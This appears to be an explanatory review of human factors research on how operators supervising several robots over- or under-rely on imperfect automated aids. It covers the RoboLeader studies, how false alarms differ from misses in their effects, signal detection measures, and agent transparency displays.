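# Overreliance and Under-reliance on Automated Aids When One Person Supervises Several Robots

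## Supervising several robots with an automated aid

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines that do much of their task themselves, watches their progress and steps in when something goes wrong. One operator can supervise several robots, such as a group of drones searching an area or the uncrewed vehicles in a mixed convoy. Each extra robot adds routes to plan, tasks to assign and warnings to read, so designers often give the operator an automated aid, which is software that recommends decisions about the robots. The operator can accept or reject each recommendation.

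An aid's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right, rarely reaches 100%. Operators overrely on an aid when they accept wrong advice or skip a check that the situation called for, and under-rely on it when they reject or ignore right advice. Both errors also occur with autopilots and alarms, but they are harder to avoid when one person supervises several robots, because that person is usually busy with another robot when advice needs checking.

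### Why several robots call for an aid

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) studied the effect of team size. Twelve people, most of them students, ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a maze with an unknown layout. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as they could, and they lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. The robots planned their own paths to any destination the operator picked, and icons showed which robots needed instructions. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting a robot's sensor data.

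The number of objects brought out of the maze rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze, and they left more robots behind than the smaller teams did. The average time operators spent on each robot differed by only 2.34 seconds between teams of two and teams of eight. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot was best to serve next at each moment, and operators chose that robot less often as the team grew. Overall, teams of four to six robots did best. That result is specific to this maze and these simulated robots, which always had their exact positions, but the difficulty of dividing attention is likely to be more general.

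A simple formula, which Crandall and Cummings tested on their data, shows where an aid comes in. Interaction time (IT) is the time an operator needs to understand a robot's situation, decide what to tell it and enter the instruction. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then go without attention before its expected performance falls below an acceptable level. The number of robots that one person can handle, known as fan-out, is roughly

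fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

For a hypothetical robot that can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the formula gives five robots per operator. A later version adds the time each robot waits for the operator to notice it to the interaction time. If that wait is 5 seconds, the result drops to four. Neither version consistently predicted the four to six robots that worked best in the maze, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about supervision than for deciding how many robots to assign to an operator.

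Suppose the 15 seconds consist of 8 to understand the situation, 5 to decide and 2 to enter the instruction. An aid that recommends the instruction removes the 5 seconds of deciding. An operator who still examines the situation before approving needs 10 seconds, so the formula allows seven robots. An operator who approves without looking needs 2 seconds, so the formula allows thirty-one. Of the 13 seconds this second operator saves, 8 are the time needed to check the aid's recommendation.

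### Why the advice is hard to check

Researchers often place automation on a ten-level scale that runs from no assistance to software that acts alone and ignores the human. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) put the kind of aid considered here at level five, where the software carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level four the software only makes suggestions, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. As the level rises, the operator does less and oversees more, and tends to lose track of the situation, which human factors researchers call being out of the loop.

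In the same study's convoy simulation, participants had to fit any checking of the aid's advice around other tasks. They supervised three vehicles, searched camera feeds for threats, read messages from a commander and answered questions about what they had passed. They also accepted or rejected route changes suggested by a software agent called RoboLeader, which was right 66% of the time. In one of the two experiments, the map showed no information about the alternative route, so participants could not have compared the two routes even with time to spare. A wrong acceptance is therefore hard to interpret. Wright and her co-authors point out, about earlier work with the same agent, that an operator who defers to the software may be careless or may have recognised that they know too little to overrule it.

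Complacency means carelessly checking the aid too little, typically while busy with other tasks. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied it in 1993 in experiments where people handled several tasks at once and left one to imperfect automation. Wright and colleagues list inexperience, high workload and a consistently reliable system among the conditions that encourage it. Complacency and overreliance are easy to confuse because researchers usually detect complacency through the errors it causes. However, an operator who approves everything unread makes no errors until the aid does. For this reason, Wright and colleagues also timed each decision and took short times as a sign of little deliberation, though a quick answer can equally mean that the case was easy.

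In a review of research on supervising multiple robots, Chen and Barnes single out spatial ability, control over attention and video game experience as traits that may affect how well an operator works with an aid.

### Trust and reliance

The usual terms for the two errors come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished the use of automation from its misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they named false alarms as a common cause. They added a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without considering the effect on the people left in charge. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, because an operator left with only the tasks the software cannot do may have neither the practice nor the information to judge the software.

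Overreliance and under-reliance both occur in practice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

Lee and See treat trust as an influence on reliance but distinct from it, so differences in trust may not fully explain how the crew and the mill workers behaved. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances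 allow. An operator may therefore trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Another may doubt the aid but accept its advice because three other robots are waiting. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance independently of trust.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did, because attitude and behaviour can differ widely. In a 1993 study cited by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on their tendency towards complacency and then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. People with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what their scores would suggest.

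Bonnie Muir wrote in 1987 that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust", meaning that a supervisor should trust a machine as much as it deserves and use it accordingly. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes the passage as the origin of the idea. In Lee and See's terms, trust above the machine's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

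Trust that is well calibrated on average can still lack resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better automation from worse. In an experiment reported in Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines*, participants undertrusted highly reliable aids and overtrusted highly unreliable ones. This suggests poor resolution, since their trust seemed to vary less than the aids' reliability. Their trust matched the aids' reliability better as they gained experience. Specificity is how closely trust is matched to a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity might trust a route planner in open country and doubt it in a town, or doubt it for an hour after a sensor fails.

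Specificity matters most when a supervisor has a single recommendation on the screen. Cancro and colleagues give the example of an aid that was right in 99% of its tests. The supervisor cannot tell from that figure whether the current case is among the 1% where the aid fails, or whether it resembles the tests at all. The researchers therefore define calibration as a decision the supervisor makes case by case.

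### The four outcomes of a recommendation

When an operator can only accept or reject, each recommendation ends in one of four ways.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **The operator rejects** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

The table can be used only if someone knows which advice was right. Experimenters know this in a simulation because they placed the threats on the map. Outside the laboratory, the right answer is often less clear. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration to problems with no settled right answer. Their objection has more force when a commander must weigh speed against risk and the aid uses a different weighting than when the choice is between two roads and one is known to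 be blocked. Benk and Sokol also note that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how often people follow the advice.

Counting only how often an operator agrees with an aid can mislead. In an invented example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two operators, A and B, each handle all 100.

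| | Operator A | Operator B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 78 | 68 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **86** | **86** | **80** |

Both operators decide correctly 86 times, six more than if they had accepted every recommendation, but their mistakes are nearly opposite. A accepts more than half of the wrong recommendations, while B rejects 12 correct ones. If accepting a wrong route counts as five times as bad as rejecting a right one, A's errors total 62 units and B's total 22. If the weights are reversed, the totals are too. Reporting only the share of correct decisions would hide these differences.

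The number of acceptances is no better as a guide, because reliance can be well calibrated overall and still be useless for deciding individual cases. A accepts 90 recommendations and B accepts 70, so neither matches the aid's reliability of 80%. An operator who accepted exactly 80 at random would match it. On average, that operator would accept 64 of the right recommendations and reject 4 of the wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepted every recommendation without checking.

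### Separating discernment from the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory offers a way to describe overreliance and under-reliance that distinguishes between how well an operator tells good advice from bad and how readily the operator accepts advice of any kind. Psychologists and engineers first used the theory to study how observers detect faint signals in noise. Applied to advice, it assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than some threshold.

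If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two acceptance rates are enough to recover the rest. Let H be the share of right advice that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong advice. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. The distance between the two curves, written d′ and called sensitivity, is then

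d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Operator A accepts 78 of 80 right recommendations and 12 of 20 wrong ones, so H is 0.975 and F is 0.60. This gives d′ = 1.96 − 0.25, or about 1.7. Operator B has H = 0.85 and F = 0.10, which gives d′ = 1.04 + 1.28, or about 2.3. B is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, although both operators judge 86 of the 100 recommendations correctly. An operator who accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

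The criterion c measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F). The operator leans neither way when c is zero and leans towards acceptance when it is negative. A's criterion is about −1.1 and B's is about 0.1. Some studies instead report beta (β), a ratio that equals 1 when the operator leans neither way and falls below 1 as the operator accepts more readily.

Some leaning towards acceptance is sensible when most advice is right. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best β is 20/80, or 0.25. A's β of about 0.15 is close to that, and moving to the best threshold would give A less than one extra correct decision. B's β of about 1.3 is far too strict for this aid. With a more lenient threshold and the same ability to tell good advice from bad, B could reach about 91 correct decisions. A therefore needs a display that makes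 bad advice easier to recognise, while B needs reasons to accept more of the aid's recommendations.

The answer also depends on how reliable the aid is. Suppose the aid is right 95 times in 100, and A and B keep their earlier acceptance rates. A now decides correctly about 95 times, no better than accepting everything, and B only about 85 times. Although both can tell good advice from bad, B would do better by accepting everything. This is one reason some researchers argue that it can be rational to check a reliable aid less.

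Experiments do not always report d′ for decisions about advice, partly because each participant makes few of them. If B had accepted three wrong recommendations instead of two, that one decision would have lowered B's d′ from 2.3 to 2.1. In the study by Wright and colleagues, each participant made 18 route decisions, about six of which involved a wrong suggestion. The researchers counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for the route decisions, and used d′ and β only for the search for threats in the camera feeds. Such counts are informative when both are reported, because a fall in wrong acceptances may mean that operators became better judges or only that they rejected more suggestions, right and wrong alike.

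### Three levels of transparency

One way to improve an operator's judgement is to show more of the information behind a recommendation. Transparency is the extent to which a display shows what the aid intends, why, and what it expects to happen. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues divided this information into three levels in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The levels follow Mica Endsley's earlier account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means, and then projects what will happen next.

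For one invented recommendation about a convoy's route, the levels might read as follows.

| SAT level | What the display adds | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and proposed action | "Goal: reach the depot by 14:00. Proposed: leave Route A at the next junction and take Route B." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "Reason: possible roadside bomb at the bridge on Route A. Route B is 2 km longer and avoids the bridge." |
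| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Expected arrival 13:50. Chance of arriving on time: 80%. No current data on the last kilometre of Route B." |

If an operator has just read a message from headquarters that engineers have cleared the bridge, the level 1 message alone leaves the operator to guess that the bridge is the reason for the detour. The level 2 message shows the conflict, so the operator can reject the advice for a good reason. The level 3 message points to the part of the recommendation that most needs a second look. In each case the information is useful because the operator can compare it with something else. A reason the operator cannot check may make the advice look sounder whether it is right or wrong, which would shift the threshold without improving d′.

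More text also takes longer to read and adds to the operator's workload, so Wright and colleagues expected that some explanation would reduce complacency and that further detail would bring it back. They compared three displays that differed in how much of the agent's reasoning (SAT level 2) they showed. The first gave only the recommendation, the second added the reason, and the third added the time at which the agent had received its information.

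### Compliance and reliance on alarms

The aid discussed so far always gives a recommendation. Many aids give a signal only when they detect a problem, so the operator also has to interpret the absence of a signal. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the aid signals a problem, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the one used above.

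Overreliance in the broad sense then takes two forms. An operator can comply with a false alarm, for instance by sending a robot on a detour around a threat that is not there, or rely on the aid's silence when it has missed a real threat. Under-reliance also takes two forms. An operator can ignore a true alarm or spend time on checks while the aid is correctly silent. False alarms give the operator a reason to doubt the aid's alarms, and misses a reason to doubt its silence.

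Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence the detector needs before it sounds. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often do this without considering how rare the problem is. If 10 of 1,000 stretches of road hold a threat, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clear stretches will sound about 59 times, and only 9 of those alarms will be true. When it stays silent, the road will be clear more than 99.8% of the time. An operator who learned to ignore the alarms and trust the silence would drive into all 10 threats, despite having judged the detector's record fairly accurately.

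## False alarms and misses from an automated robot leader

An aid that plans routes for robots works partly like an alarm. It recommends a new route when it detects a problem on the current one, and otherwise leaves the display unchanged. A false alarm is a detour around a hazard that isn't there, and a miss is a route that still runs into a real one. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida developed one such aid, an agent called RoboLeader, in 2009. In 2011 some of them compared how the two kinds of error affected operators.

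### How RoboLeader plans a route

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes its software agent as a surrogate for the operator. The operator makes the high-level decisions, and the agent turns them into detailed commands for less capable robots. It plans a new route when an area becomes hostile or blocked, when a high-priority place needs searching, or when a robot breaks down and recovery forces have to reach it.

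The software checks whether any robot's planned route crosses a hostile area. If one does, the software picks a drivable point on each side of the area and calculates a path between them. The path stays close to the edge of the area so the robot keeps as much of its original search route as possible. The software then joins the new stretch to the old route and shows the result to the operator, who can approve or change it.

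The software plans a path by moving from each intersection to the neighbouring one with the shortest straight-line distance to the destination, until it arrives. An operator may prefer another street for reasons that are not in the software's data. Chen and colleagues call such reasons "implicit goals" and give them as one argument for keeping a human in charge.

The software could also miss a hazard, because it replans only for robots that its data mark as affected by an event. If a hazard is missing from the data, the operator gets no recommendation, and the display looks the same as it would if the road were clear. A hazard reported by mistake would produce a detour that looks the same as a necessary one.

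### Four robots and eight

Chen and colleagues first tested whether RoboLeader helped. Thirty people from the Orlando area searched a simulated town for ten insurgents and ten roadside bombs, once with four robots and once with eight. In each scenario, three obstacles and three warnings from an intelligence network forced a change of route. The group without RoboLeader had to notice each event and reroute the robot themselves, while the group with RoboLeader received a recommendation they could accept or modify. The robots could not recognise targets, so both groups had to find the insurgents and bombs in the video feeds.

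| Average per participant | 4 robots, no RoboLeader | 8 robots, no RoboLeader | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Score on situation awareness questions | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating | 67.4 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 |

Doubling the team from four robots to eight made every measure in the table significantly worse, probably because people had four more video feeds to watch. In the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings, adding robots beyond six stopped helping but did no harm. RoboLeader made no significant difference to any of these measures, but people with it finished a scenario in 20.7 minutes on average, compared with 23.8 minutes for people without it.

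Participants had to click on a small video image to enlarge it and identify a target. Those with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often. Chen and colleagues interpreted this as complacency, but fewer clicks do not show that people checked RoboLeader's routes less, because the clicks were for finding targets, which RoboLeader did not do. Missions with RoboLeader were also shorter, which left less time for clicking, and the number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found. The researchers did not vary how often RoboLeader was right, so they also could not test whether people accepted bad routes.

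### Chasing a truck

A year later, in *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) had the agent plan the pursuit of a moving target. Twenty-eight people used four ground robots to corner a truck that drove through a town at about three miles per hour, while a drone overhead reported its position. They also watched the robots' video feeds for insurgents. RoboLeader identified the intersections the truck could escape through and calculated a path from each robot to each intersection. It sent the nearest robot to its intersection, then the next nearest, and so on.

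Every participant worked with four levels of help. In the manual condition, they placed all the waypoints themselves. In two semi-autonomous conditions, they chose each robot's destination and RoboLeader planned the path. One of these two conditions also included bar graphs that showed how well the robots were closing in. In the condition the researchers called fully automated, RoboLeader also recommended the destinations, and participants could accept, modify or reject its plans.

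With manual control, 63% of participants cornered the truck. When RoboLeader planned the paths, 96% succeeded without the graphs and 86% with them. In the fully automated condition, 86% succeeded. Participants also rated their workload lower with RoboLeader, at 58.4 on average compared with 63.9 without it. They found 61 to 64% of the insurgents in every condition, so the effort RoboLeader saved did not improve their search.

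Participants trapped the truck no more often under full automation than in the semi-autonomous conditions, but they achieved significantly higher "encapsulation scores". RoboLeader calculated those scores with the same method it used to plan the chase, which gave its own plans an advantage. The share of participants who trapped the truck is a fairer measure. It shows that RoboLeader's help was better than none, but does not show that recommending destinations was better than planning paths.

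Both of these tests measured what the human and the agent achieved together, without separating good advice from bad. An operator who approved every plan without reading it could therefore have done well in both.

### Advice with built-in mistakes

In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) deliberately made RoboLeader's advice unreliable. Participants managed four ground robots with a version of RoboLeader that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its mistakes were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses, which gave four versions in total. The researchers also varied the scene's visual density by adding or removing friendly soldiers.

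Participants mainly detected targets and edited the robots' routes, but they also answered communications and monitored gauges. The researchers measured their situation awareness too. Whether the errors were false alarms or misses affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, all of which depend on scanning the screen. Visual density also affected several measures.

In their account of the truck chase, Chen and colleagues reported that misses did more harm than false alarms to the task of finding safe routes. This is plausible given how RoboLeader works. An operator can compare an unnecessary detour it recommends with the map, but nothing prompts the operator to look for a hazard it misses. The operator has to find the hazard while searching four video feeds, and then plan the detour by hand, as people without RoboLeader did in the first test.

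When a robot drives into a hazard the agent missed, the operator may have trusted the lack of a warning and not looked at the map, which is overreliance. Or they may have stopped trusting the agent, checked the map often, and still overlooked the hazard. Similarly, operators who edit routes better when the agent gives false alarms may be checking carefully or may only be in the habit of rejecting detours. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know where operators look and how quickly they respond.

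### Spatial ability and attentional control

Some differences in performance in the same experiment were linked to the participants rather than the agent. Participants with higher spatial ability did better at detecting targets and editing routes, the two tasks that needed the most visual scanning. Attentional control, a person's ability to focus attention and shift it when needed, had more effect on communication and gauge monitoring. Chen, Barnes and Kenny specify in their Army report, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, that participants assessed their own attentional control, so this measure reflects what they believed about themselves.

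In the earlier RoboLeader tests, the researchers measured spatial ability by asking people to decide whether pairs of rotated cubes were the same and by testing their sense of direction. In the comparison of four and eight robots, people who scored higher on these exercises found more insurgents and bombs, with or without RoboLeader. Those who reported better attentional control found the work less demanding but did not find significantly more targets. In the truck chase, neither trait significantly affected how well people cornered the truck or found insurgents. Chen and colleagues suspected that the truck was too slow for spatial ability to matter much.

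Most of these results concern overall performance and don't show that people with different abilities react differently to false alarms and misses. An earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence (2009) comes closer. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, people with low attentional control did better than those with high attentional control when the software that pointed out targets gave many false alarms, and worse when it missed many targets.

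One explanation is that people who find it hard to divide their attention follow an aid more closely, whether it is prone to false alarms or to misses. They keep responding to an alarm-prone aid, so they benefit from its true alarms. When a miss-prone aid gives no alarm, they assume nothing is wrong and overlook what it missed. If this explanation is right, the same display could encourage under-reliance in one operator and overreliance in another.

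### Why the two errors should affect different behaviour

The account that most of these experiments test comes from Meyer, who in 2001 separated compliance with an aid's alarms from reliance on its silence. The argument rests on two probabilities. Let p be the share of cases that contain a hazard, h the share of hazards that the aid flags, and f the share of clear cases that it flags by mistake. Then

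P(hazard, given an alarm) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

P(hazard, given silence) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 20 of 100 stretches of road contain a hazard, and two aids each make ten mistakes. One aid makes only false alarms and the other only misses, so both are 90% reliable.

| | Ten false alarms | Ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 30 | 10 |
| Alarms that are true | 20 (67%) | 10 (100%) |
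| Silent cases | 70 | 90 |
| Silent cases that hide a hazard | 0 (0%) | 10 (11%) |

When the false-alarm-prone aid sounds an alarm, an operator who is busy with another robot leaves that robot to inspect the road and sometimes finds nothing. After a few false alarms, the operator trusts the next one less and may finish the current task or check the evidence before acting, so compliance falls. Reliance should stay high, because the aid's silence is still completely trustworthy and the operator has no reason to monitor the road between alarms.

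With the miss-prone aid, the operator eventually finds a hazard that the aid did not flag, so silence no longer means that the road is clear. If an unnoticed hazard causes a loss of 100 units, each silent case carries an expected loss of about 11, and checking the road is worthwhile if the check itself loses less than that. The operator checks more often, so reliance falls and the other robots get less attention. Compliance should stay high because the alarms are always true.

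The prediction depends on operators judging the aid's alarms and its silences separately. An operator who concluded only that the aid is often wrong might reduce both compliance and reliance. False alarms seem more likely than misses to create that impression, because each one interrupts the operator, while a miss can go unnoticed.

### Where pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the account by tracking pilots' eyes. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated uncrewed aircraft to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they searched an image of the ground for small, camouflaged targets. They also monitored gauges for failures in the aircraft's systems, and ten failures occurred over the flights. If a pilot did not respond to a failure within 30 seconds,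 the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

One group of pilots monitored the gauges without help. Three other groups heard an alert when the software detected a failure. The software made no errors for the first of these groups, three false alarms and one miss for the second, and three misses and one false alarm for the third. The researchers counted both imperfect versions as 60% reliable, and told pilots which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur.

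| | No alerts | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges while not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the ground image while not busy | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
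| Camouflaged targets found while not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The time pilots took to first look at the gauges supports the prediction about compliance. Pilots whose system erred mostly by missing failures looked as quickly after an alert as pilots whose alerts were always right. Although at least two thirds of their alerts were true, pilots whose system erred mostly by giving false alarms took 16 seconds to look, only slightly less than pilots without alerts needed to notice a failure. After looking, they also took several seconds longer to respond than the group with perfect alerts, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking that the alert was genuine.

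The results for reliance are in the expected direction but weaker. Pilots who expected misses spent more time looking at the gauges and less looking at the ground than those who expected false alarms. They also found fewer camouflaged targets, but the differences between the four groups on that task could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and each group had only about ten pilots. The pilots who expected misses also watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts, but they detected far fewer failures when busy.

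In this experiment, false alarms made pilots respond late to alerts and kept them checking the gauges between alerts. The false-alarm-prone software flagged nearly every real failure, so pilots could safely have ignored the gauges until an alert sounded, as those with perfect alerts largely did. Instead they looked at the gauges about twice as much as that group, and about as much as pilots without alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made them suspicious of the system in general. The loss of reliance did limited harm, though, since it did not noticeably reduce their attention to the ground image.

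Dixon and Wickens then reported two further experiments with similar tasks in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). The experiments had 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent of each other. The word "relatively" is important because false alarms had caused extra monitoring in the eye-tracking experiment.

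These findings seem at odds with the RoboLeader experiment. Busy pilots detected fewer system failures when their aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures, while RoboLeader's operators had more trouble finding safe routes when the agent missed hazards. This may be because a pilot could find an unflagged failure by glancing at gauges in a fixed place on the screen, whereas an operator of ground robots had to find the hazard somewhere on a map and then work out a new route. If so, misses do more harm when the aid's work is harder to do by hand.

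Designers usually prefer a sensitive alarm setting, which gives many false alarms but few misses, as Wickens and colleagues note. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice in software that looks for underwater mines in sonar images. A sensitive setting protects against missed hazards only while operators still respond promptly. In the eye-tracking experiment, busy pilots whose alerts were prone to false alarms detected 42% of system failures, while pilots without any alerts detected 92%.

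### Errors that are equally easy to notice

A false alarm makes a sound and a miss does not, so the earlier experiments left open whether operators were reacting to the kind of error or to how noticeable it was. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two errors equally noticeable in an experiment reported in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, which *Human Factors* published online in February 2026. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones using a collision avoidance aid that was prone to false alarms or to misses.

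Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of error, but behaviour differed. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The pattern therefore does not depend on false alarms being easier to notice. Equally distrustful operators can ignore alarms from an aid prone to false alarms, but look for problems themselves when an aid prone to misses gives no alarm.

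The experiment does not show whether false alarms reduce reliance. Reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, but both could have reduced it. Wickens and colleagues could detect such a loss because they had a comparison group with perfect alerts. In their data, too, pilots with false alarms monitored the gauges less than pilots with misses. The evidence better supports the idea that each error mainly affects one behaviour than the idea that each affects only one.

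An operator's estimate of an aid's reliability also depends on how recently the aid made errors. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* describes a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision avoidance system. The kind of error affected how people behaved after alarms and during silences, and recent errors lowered their trust and their estimate of the system's reliability. A supervisor who has just dealt with a false alarm may therefore underrate an aid whose overall record has not changed much.

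Distrust can also spread from one robot to another. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis by Jackson (2026), had participants monitor two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. One drone's automation was perfect, while the other's was either 60% or 90% reliable and made either false alarms or misses. Participants trusted and used the perfect automation less when the other drone's was 60% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. Separating a single aid's errors into false alarms and misses does not capture this kind of under-reliance, since the operator is rejecting good advice about one robot because of mistakes about another.

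## Choosing between two plans for a mixed team of vehicles

RoboLeader proposed one new route at a time. In another group of experiments, the aid gives the operator two complete plans and recommends one, so the operator always has an alternative to compare with the advice. Researchers have used this task to test whether a more transparent display helps people notice when the aid recommends the worse plan.

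### Six vehicles and an agent with gaps in its information

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant directed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats, all simulated and uncrewed. ("UxV" means any uncrewed vehicle.) Before each mission, the participant monitored the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, only two of which mattered for the mission. The messages could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or information from the commander. The participant then received the commander's objective, and a software agent offered Plan A, its top recommendation, and Plan B, its backup. The participant chose a plan after weighing the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each.

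Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions, so the agent was 62.5% reliable. In those missions, the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in what the commander wanted or new intelligence. The facts it displayed were always accurate. To recognize the agent's mistake, participants had to notice that a message they had already read made Plan A unsuitable.

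Suppose the agent recommends a boat because it will arrive first, but the commander has since sent a message that staying unseen matters more than speed. A participant who remembers the message and knows that the agent chose the boat for its speed has good reason to pick Plan B.

### What each display added

Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The displays followed the three SAT levels, and each included everything in the one before.

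| Display | Text | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only (level 1) | The basic plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat" | No graphics about the agent's reasoning |
| Reasons (levels 1 and 2) | A text box on the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles, their suitability and the environment | A "sprocket" whose wedges showed each factor by their size and colour |
| Uncertainty (levels 1 to 3) | A bullet point such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | A see-through wedge for an uncertain factor and a see-through icon for the vehicle |

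The third display combined predicted outcomes with uncertainty, which *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) later tested separately. The three displays also differed in the amount of text and graphics, so the experiment cannot show whether the wedges or the sentences had more effect.

Each person used all three displays, so Mercado and colleagues could compare the same person's results across them. Differences between people in spatial ability, which affected how well they worked with RoboLeader, would therefore have had less influence on the comparison.

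### Better choices without more time

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the fullest account of the acceptance and rejection rates. The first two rows of the table below use its reported rates and gains. The other rows are approximate values calculated from these.

| | Plan only | Reasons | Uncertainty |
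|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Missions in which participants chose Plan A | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

People with the plan-only display did only slightly better than someone who always chose Plan A, who would have been right 62.5% of the time. Adding the agent's reasons significantly increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding information about uncertainty did not significantly change correct acceptances any further, but raised correct rejections by 14 points.

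Bhaskara's explanation is that the uncertainty information encouraged people to question the agent. But if it had only made them more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of its correct recommendations, and they did not. They chose Plan A about equally often with all three displays. The difference was in which recommendations they accepted, so d′ more than doubles in the table while c hardly changes.

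Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so a gain of 14 percentage points amounts to about four extra correct rejections for every ten participants.

Participants also rated their trust in the agent on a seven-point scale, separately for how it analysed information and how it suggested decisions. Trust in its analysis did not differ between displays, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, since the supporting information was accurate throughout. Trust in its suggested decisions was higher with the uncertainty display than with the plan-only display, and trust with the reasons display did not differ significantly from either. The researchers analysed only the ratings that people gave after their first eight missions, so this comparison is between different people, unlike the one for accuracy.

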